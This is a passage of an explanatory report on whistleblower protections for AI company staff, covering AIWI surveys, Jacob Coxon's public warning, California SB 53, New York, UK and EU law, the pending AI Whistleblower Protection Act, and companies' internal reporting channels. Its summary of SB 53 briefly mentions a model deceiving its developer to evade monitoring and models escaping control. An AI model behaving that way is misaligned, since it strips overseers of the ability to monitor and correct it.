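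At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Even a report made within a year may come too late for an AAL-1 audit, which can be finished in a few weeks. An auditor who wants to hear from employees in time would have to tell them at the start that the audit is taking place and how to make contact.

### What staff know about their options

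AI company staff may not know where to take a concern. When Koch described the results of an AIWI survey of these employees, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy. He said that 55 percent of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. Most had received no training. More than 90 percent could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

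About half also doubted their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. The worry is sensible, because a false alarm could harm colleagues and make the next warning easier to ignore. Company secrecy adds to the doubt. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that he often could not tell the person at the next desk what he was working on. An engineer who cannot ask a colleague whether a test result is normal has to guess, and it is safest for her career to assume that somebody else has dealt with it.

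The survey has serious weaknesses. Koch gave no sample size, and AIWI was still collecting answers. AIWI recruited respondents through its own network and a public call, so they may not be typical. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing probably know more about the subject than their colleagues, so ignorance may be even more common than the figures suggest. They may also be more distrustful than average.

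Some employees distrust even the channels they know about. One anonymous respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified which employees had taken whistleblowing training. If so, employees could have come under suspicion just for learning how to report a problem.

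Monitoring gives employees another reason for caution. Specialists from two organisations told GAO that many employers can monitor staff communications and may find evidence of a report in them. According to AIWI's case collection, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with records of who had seen the information. A company has good reasons to trace the theft of trade secrets, but the same tool could identify a whistleblower, and employees cannot tell in advance how the company will use it.

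A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, may provide better figures. It covers staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, with questions about what concerns they could raise, which channels they would use and what holds them back. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and questions about industry details help to filter out impostors. AIWI plans to publish the results, but it campaigns for whistleblowers and so is not a neutral pollster. An auditor with access to a company could get a more reliable answer by putting similar questions to a random sample of staff.

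### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Some employees avoid the official channels and speak to the public after leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had already raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving into safety work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he argued that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI.

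Senators and representatives from both parties, including some who had rarely taken part in debates about AI, called for new rules that week, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay.

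The warning's effect is harder to judge. Six members of the House had proposed mandatory security audits in July, and Senate leaders had been working on their own bill since at least that month. California's governor signed the state's new law on AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, too soon for the warning to have shaped its text. By the end of that week, the White House still had not released its confidential framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Coxon did not start these efforts, but he probably gave them more attention and urgency.

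He also did not expose any hidden misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. News outlets called him a whistleblower, but his main complaint was about a race the companies were running openly. His forecast that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI was an opinion, like Hinton's warnings.

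Two other former insiders testified with him, both under subpoena. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, described trying to change a contract between Google and the Pentagon. He sent the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. According to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, who had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. An auditor could check this account against emails and dates, but it came too late to affect the signing. Kokotajlo spoke about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened two years after he left OpenAI, and he relied on what the company had disclosed.

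Coxon did make one claim that an auditor could test. He told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. An auditor could pick recent code changes at random and ask who reviewed them and for how long. But Coxon can no longer see that code, so the auditor would need help from someone who still works there.

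## Which employees does the law protect, and what would pending bills add?

Whether an engineer can safely report a concealed test result depends on where she works, what job she has and whether her employer has broken a law. Private-sector whistleblowers in the US have no federal protection by default, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI. Congress has passed whistleblower statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but none for AI. Staff at AI companies therefore depend mostly on state law, and on securities law if their employer has deceived investors. Employees in Britain and the EU have somewhat broader rights.

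| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Job back, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | Catastrophic risks, even lawful ones, and violations of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues | Court orders, legal fees |
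| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law and substantial dangers to the public | Supervisors, public bodies | Job back, lost pay, punitive damages |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, designated regulators, sometimes others | Compensation without a cap |
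| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each member state |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 (US) | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and related offences | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Job back, lost pay, damages |
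| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, pending) | Employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, badly handled dangers | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress, supervisors | Job back, double back pay, damages |

### California's general law

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) applies to employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, even if such reporting is part of her job. The employer also may not punish her because it suspects she is about to report something, or punish a relative of hers who works there.

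An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee, pay her lost wages, and pay her a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice to staff at California State University, Dominguez Hills.

The section's exception for trade secrets lets employers act against staff who break the confidentiality of such information. Results from tests of an unreleased model could easily qualify. However, as LawAI explains, a 2016 federal law gives immunity to someone who passes a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

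Neither rule therefore protects an engineer who knows about something dangerous but lawful. Until recently, hardly any law governed AI safety testing, so most of what could go wrong in it fell into this category.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed this by giving AI companies legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have additional duties. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so in January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, though there are probably more by now.

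A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of those risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

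Each of these duties widens the protection of section 1102.5, because that section covers reports about violations of any law. In the earlier example, a company published only the result of a second, gentler biology test. If the published figure misleads readers about a catastrophic risk, the company may have broken SB 53. Any employee with reasonable cause to think so would be protected in reporting it, including the staff member who only noticed the number change between drafts. The company might reply that the second test was fairer, but the employee would not have to disprove that to be protected.

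SB 53 also created a separate, much narrower protection for reporting dangers that break no law. It covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring also counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

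LawAI points out that courts could read this definition broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since that work includes protecting the weights. A narrow one might cover only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who schedules jobs on a computing cluster cannot know in advance whether the definition covers her.

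The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help does not qualify.

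To meet this test, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and the statute sets no minimum probability. An employee who sees a model give a novice working instructions for a pathogen could reasonably believe that more than 50 people are at risk without forecasting an attack. Some critics think nobody could meet the test in advance. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball". That overstates the difficulty, but the threshold does rule out many serious dangers, and an employee who is unsure whether hers qualifies will probably consult a lawyer or stay silent.

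A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or private auditors. LawAI notes that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term might not include members of Congress. The Attorney General may pass a report to other parts of government but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security, and the report is exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports each year, which should give the first official indication of how often AI staff use the law.

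### The internal process, the burden of proof and the penalties

Large frontier developers must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

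An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this process, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI observes that someone could therefore use the process properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

The burden of proof is more favourable to employees. Under SB 53, a dismissed employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. It can do this if her manager kept good records of poor performance, but it will struggle if he first wrote down his complaints after her report.

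A court can also order the company to keep her in her job while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. In deciding, the court has to consider how her treatment might frighten her colleagues. For an employee whose shares vest every few months, keeping the job may be worth more than compensation two years later.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation does not apply to retaliation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. For retaliation, LawAI points to the Labor Code's $10,000 penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue and $10,000 is 0.002 percent. The $10,000 penalty may not apply when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, because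 it is for violations of section 1102.5, which covers only reports of unlawful conduct.

The real deterrent against retaliation is a lawsuit by the employee, and SB 53 leaves unclear how much the employee could win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages and not setting a proper deadline for suing. Both gaps are likely to make cases longer and more expensive, which favours the company.

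### The late changes to SB 53

SB 53 originally protected many more people. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature described protections for "employees and contractors", and the San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote, amendments narrowed the protections to employees responsible for critical safety incidents. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, one of several changes meant to answer opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The same round of bargaining removed the mandatory audit and the protections for many of the people who could have told an auditor what was missing.

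The narrowing disappointed several early supporters. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called it "concerning". The governor's panel of experts had recommended covering contractors and third parties. AI companies often have more contractors than employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result. He argued that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly, and that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets and in not being "dragged in public or in private". The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, emphasised that it protected reports about unsafe practices that may be legal, which he believed no law had done before. The San Francisco Public Press disputes this, since federal laws on aviation, cars and railways have protected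 such reports for years, including reports by contractors.

Gandhi's argument would be stronger if the bill had protected leaks to the press. SB 53 protects confidential reports to officials and inside the company, and a contractor who writes to the Attorney General exposes no more of the company's secrets than an employee who does the same. Contractors may move between competing companies more often than employees do, which is a reason to control what they take with them, but not a good reason to let a company punish them for telling the state about a danger.

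SB 53 protects covered employees who report certain risks before any harm occurs. Its list of incidents that have already caused harm determines which employees are covered, not which dangers they may report. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates its case on one important point when it reports that, apart from predictions of catastrophe and violations of law, employees are protected only if harm has already happened. Its comparison table makes the same mistake by marking SB 53 as offering no protection beforehand. Wiener told the newspaper that the law applies "before or after" harm, which is closer to the text.

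Other critics think even the final version goes too far. *More on SB 53*, a Substack post, warns of "serious side-effects" and notes that California already had significant general protections. Those protections did not cover dangers that broke no law, however. The post also traces the whistleblower clauses in AI bills to the companies' founding belief that their work might be catastrophic, which has shaped how their employees think. That may explain why such clauses are popular, but it doesn't show whether they work.

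### New York, Britain and the EU

New York enacted its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The act relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. This helps them because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. Section 740 also covers individual contractors, and LawAI notes that a danger to a single person can be enough. An employee who goes to a public body must normally have made a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, but there are exceptions, such as when she reasonably fears that her supervisor would destroy evidence.

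Illinois also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Someone who tests models in New York or Chicago may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting, in the public interest, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The term "worker" is broad and includes agency staff. Any contract clause that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. If an employer dismisses someone for whistleblowing, a tribunal can award compensation without the usual upper limit.

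The difficulty in Britain is finding the right recipient for a disclosure. A worker has the strongest protection if she tells her employer or a regulator on an official list, and each listed regulator handles particular subjects. Britain has no single regulator for AI. The Information Commissioner could deal with misuse of personal data and the Health and Safety Executive with dangers at work, but neither is an obvious place to report that a model helps with cyberattacks. Wider disclosures, such as those to a journalist, must meet stricter conditions.

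The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers more people than any of these laws. It can protect employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and suppliers' staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a whistleblower's report. Whistleblowers may go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

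But the Directive protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company might breach the Act by hiding a dangerous test result from the European Commission's AI Office, but it is less clear that hiding the result from a private auditor would be a breach.

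The AI Office opened an online reporting tool for AI Act breaches in November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive covered such reports. People who work with a model's developer can use it in any official EU language and can remain anonymous even when answering follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use it too, since European rules apply to models sold in Europe, but it is doubtful that the Directive would help her if her employer then dismissed her in California.

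### Staff of listed companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a securities law passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud against shareholders or violations of the SEC's rules. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department takes too long. Her employer cannot force her into private arbitration, where a hired arbitrator decides the dispute out of public view.

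The wording on who is covered has mattered a great deal. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under this law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the law also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors.

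Google and Meta have been listed for years, so section 806 already protected their staff. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Before then, they could accuse Anthropic of deceiving its private investors, but section 806 did not protect them from retaliation. The listing also requires Anthropic to make regular public statements about its business and its risks, any of which can turn out to be false.

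The protection still depends on whether investors were misled. Section 806 does not protect an engineer merely for reporting that a model is dangerous. But a listed company might tell investors that independent auditors have reviewed all its results on dangerous capabilities. An engineer who knows that the auditors did not see the worst result could be reporting securities fraud by saying so, if that result would matter to a reasonable investor. A company that advertises its audits to investors therefore takes a greater risk if it deceives the auditors, because more of its employees can report the deception with protection.

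A separate rule, SEC Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, which is why OpenAI insiders could invoke it in 2024. Gitau and colleagues stress that the SEC can act even if the agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. This is useful because an employee silenced by her contract leaves no evidence that she would otherwise have spoken.

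The rule protects only communication with the SEC. A contract could comply by allowing reports about securities violations, yet still appear to forbid employees from contacting a safety regulator. California law partly fills this gap. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and section 1102.5 bans employer policies that prevent any employee from reporting violations.

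### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would directly protect people who report AI dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a matching bill. The act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it would apply to AI in general, with no threshold for computing power or revenue.

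Under the bill, covered workers could report an AI-related violation of federal law, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not break any law or, unlike under SB 53, threaten a minimum number of people. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this the bill's most important contribution. They add that the bill would probably not protect workers who raise highly speculative future harms or go to the media.

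A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and get a jury trial. If she wins, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and she would not have to go to arbitration first.

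Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before she can go to court. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it borrows the procedure of an aviation law that allows only 90 days. An engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose her claim, even though the bill gives her up to six years, or longer on some readings, to go to court. Congress could remove the doubt by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

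The bill offers no reward. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that a whistleblower might still receive money through a qui tam suit if the company defrauded the federal government.

The bill has broad support. Twenty-two organisations endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, and in mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold saw little opposition from industry. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

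### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues, who work with AIWI and a think tank called the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but propose about a dozen changes. Their most technical proposal is to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that this wording would require a whistleblower to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and would let the company cite any response, even a cosmetic one, in its defence.

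The problem is real but smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects reports about conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be such a failure. An employee would therefore not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But an engineer who finds a danger often doesn't know what management is doing about it, and might feel obliged to wait. Deleting the words would let her report the danger at once. The argument for keeping them is that companies need a chance to fix problems before the government gets involved, but employees who want to give them that chance can report internally under the same bill.

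Gitau and colleagues also propose an amendment that would protect outside evaluators. The bill protects people whom a company pays for their work, but a researcher at an outside evaluation organisation works for that organisation, and often no money changes hands between it and the AI company. If she sees that the AI company has selectively reported its results and tells a regulator, the bill would probably not protect her from retaliation by the company, which could bar her from its systems or press her employer to take her off the project. The amendment would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would ban retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work. California's AB 1405 wouldn't help her, because it protects an audit firm's staff when they report on their own firm.

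Gitau and colleagues would also have the bill name equity explicitly in its remedies, which seems an easy way to remove a large fear about losing unvested shares. Self-reported data put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If the engineer from the earlier example, who has $3 million in unvested shares and a cash salary of $300,000, lost her job and won her case a year later, double back pay would come to $600,000. That is about 18 percent of the $3.3 million she would have lost in salary and shares. Reinstatement might restore her shares, and a court might count them as damages, but the case law is unsettled.

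They also propose making deliberate retaliation a crime and fining companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Under federal law, retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence can already bring up to ten years in prison, but this doesn't cover reports about dangers that break no law. Smaller changes would protect reports about violations of state AI laws and, as another California law does, presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless shown otherwise. Another would ban secrecy agreements that discourage reports about AI, as Rule 21F-17 does for securities.

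For employees on work visas, dismissal can also mean having to leave the country. The amendments would treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case is pending. An employee who expected to be dismissed anyway might file a report just to stay. The proposal would partly guard against this by requiring documentary evidence of the report and of what the employer did next.

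The most contentious amendment would protect some disclosures to the public, for example when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Gitau and colleagues concede that this would be new in the US, though the EU and Britain allow it in limited circumstances. LawAI's general warning about overbroad laws applies strongly here, because publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments copy it. Bullock and Arnold also think it sensible that the bill protects only disclosures to officials and internal recipients, since this keeps trade secrets away from competitors. A compromise would be to protect a public statement that a danger exists but not the technical details. Sayidali and colleagues were still campaigning for a stronger bill in August, but none of the proposed changes can take effect unless Congress passes a bill they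 can be attached to.

### The wider federal proposals

Other bills could strengthen protection without mentioning whistleblowers, by creating more legal duties whose violation employees could report. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed, would require companies to publish information about frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Saxena does not list whistleblower protection among these duties. But if the bill passed and a company deceived its verification organisation, the company might be violating federal law, and a Californian employee could report that under section 1102.5.

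The same reasoning applies to the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and to the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside companies. An employee who knows that her company lied to a federal evaluator is in a much stronger legal position than one who knows it lied to a private auditor, because lying to the federal government on a material point is already a crime.

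New federal rules could also weaken protection by replacing state ones. The September version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and employees there would have lost the benefit of any state duty that the federal law did not repeat. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

### A contractor with a withheld test result

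A case adapted from Bullock and Arnold illustrates the gaps. A freelance tester for a large AI company in San Francisco learns that a new model can, with a little manipulation, help a person plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and leaves the result out of the material it gives its auditor. It says nothing publicly about the result, and no law requires it to show the auditor everything. The tester tells the Attorney General, and the company ends her contract.

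| Law | Would it protect her? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably not | The company has apparently broken no law |
| SB 53 | No | The damage is below $1 billion and a person directs the attack |
| New York, section 740 | Probably, if she worked there | It covers contractors and lawful dangers, but she should normally tell the company first |
| UK law | Perhaps, if she worked there | The attacks would have to endanger someone's health or safety, and she would need a suitable recipient |
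| EU Directive | Only if she worked there and the company breached the AI Act | Deceiving a private auditor may not be a breach |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Only if the company is listed and misled investors | What it told them about its tests or audits |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if Congress passes it | She would need a reasonable belief that the company responded badly to a substantial danger |

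California law may protect her even though she is a contractor. LawAI describes contractors as outside the state's whistleblower law but thinks that some who work full time for one company could argue that they are employees. The Labor Code generally presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. To do that, the company must show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business, and testing models is plainly part of an AI company's business. The presumption has exceptions for some professional services, so she could not be certain of winning. If an agency supplied her, section 1102.5 might also apply to the AI company, because it covers certain companies that use agency workers.

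Her claim fails in California because the company's conduct was lawful, but small changes to the facts would reverse the outcome. Suppose the company's published framework promised to give outside assessors every result on dangerous cyber capabilities. Leaving one out would breach the framework, which SB 53 makes a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 would then protect her if she counts as an employee. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require the developer to show them everything. An auditor could therefore ask the company to add a promise of full disclosure to its framework before the audit begins. An honest company would lose very little by agreeing, and its employees would have legal protection if they reported that it broke the promise.

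## How do the companies' own reporting channels work?

Employees who want to report a danger usually start inside the company. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give some staff an anonymous way to report internally, but the companies decide most of the details. Those details matter to auditors too, because a good channel produces a record of the problems staff have already reported.

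### The path of a report

In a well-built channel, the engineer whose company published only the gentler of two biology tests, with 3 successes in 100 instead of 12, can file her report from her own computer at home. She uses a website run by an outside firm, which gives her a random password and does not ask for her name. She can log in later to answer questions, so an investigator need not drop her report because it was too vague to check. But if only five people saw the unpublished test, the report's content may identify her, so whoever receives it should pass on as little of it as possible.

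Someone then has to decide whether to investigate. Ganz and Koch recommend that the channel be independent of the executives and the legal team, and ideally controlled by the board. They also recommend that staff be able to report directly to the board. The investigator needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether the gentler test was a fair correction. If the engineer accuses the head of research, her report should go to a board committee without passing through his office.

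Deadlines make it harder for the company to ignore a report. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Three months is far too long if the company plans to release the model next week, so the investigator should also be able to ask the board to delay the release.

When the case closes, the engineer should learn the result and be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. The company should then check for at least a year that nobody is punishing her. This follow-up is one of 29 features that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, looks for when it rates AI companies' reporting channels.

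The company should make a dated log entry for each step, recording when the report arrived, who read it, what evidence they examined and why they closed the case. An auditor could read a sample of closed cases with the names removed. If the company closed the engineer's report in two days without looking at the original test results, the auditor would know which results to ask for.

### The campaign for publication

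In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories began the Publish Your Policies campaign, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All six said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published one. The campaign also asked companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how many whistleblowers later left the company. None of the six published these figures. By contrast, 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

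AIWI argues that publishing its reporting policy does a company no harm, since the rules contain no trade secrets. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that at least one company had responded by sending his organisation a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not name it. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks. A separate policy on breaches of the law remains internal. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one.

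The other four had still not published a full policy by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google and Meta describe some of their channels in public codes of conduct. Google, Meta and xAI have also answered the institute's survey questions about their internal rules, but outsiders cannot check those answers against the text of the rules.

| Company | What is public | Who may report | On what subjects | Who receives reports |
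|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Breaches of law or company policy, and AI safety concerns | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous line |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Breaches of the framework (an internal policy covers the law) | The officer in charge of the framework |
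| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct | Employees, contractors and several other groups | Law, safety framework, lawful dangers, misleading statements | Board, compliance, legal, HR and others |
| Meta | Code of conduct | Employees, contractors and several other groups | Law, safety framework, lawful dangers, misleading statements | For AI risks, a planned route to the chief AI officer and others |
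| xAI | No policy | Not stated | Breaches of law | Managers, legal or HR |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely heavily on the companies' survey answers. xAI's answers date from 2025, and Google said in 2026 that nothing had changed since then.

Microsoft was not part of AIWI's campaign or FLI's ratings, but FLI cites it as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics. Company-wide figures would be of limited use to an AI auditor, however, unless they separated reports about AI safety from complaints about expenses or harassment.

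### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out one procedure for misconduct and another for "AI safety concerns". What happens to the engineer's report could depend on which procedure is used.

Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking OpenAI's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, then assigns the report to an investigation team. It promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and similar departments, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. If the complaint was about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

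Under OpenAI's policy, an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It doesn't have to involve a broken rule, so the category is much broader than what most whistleblower law covers. But the review of such a concern is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can take no further action. Otherwise they can refer the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure.

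If the engineer writes that the published test understates the danger, compliance might close the matter after finding that the responsible managers knew about both tests and chose the gentler one. She has a much better claim to an investigation if she writes that a manager intentionally broke a safety policy. The same facts could support either report, but she may not know what the manager intended.

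OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a less formal procedure, since many safety disputes are honest disagreements and researchers would become defensive if every objection led to an investigation. But that isn't a reason for safety concerns to have no deadlines.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight. But AIWI found that the policy still had no way to appeal, no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from Legal and the executives.

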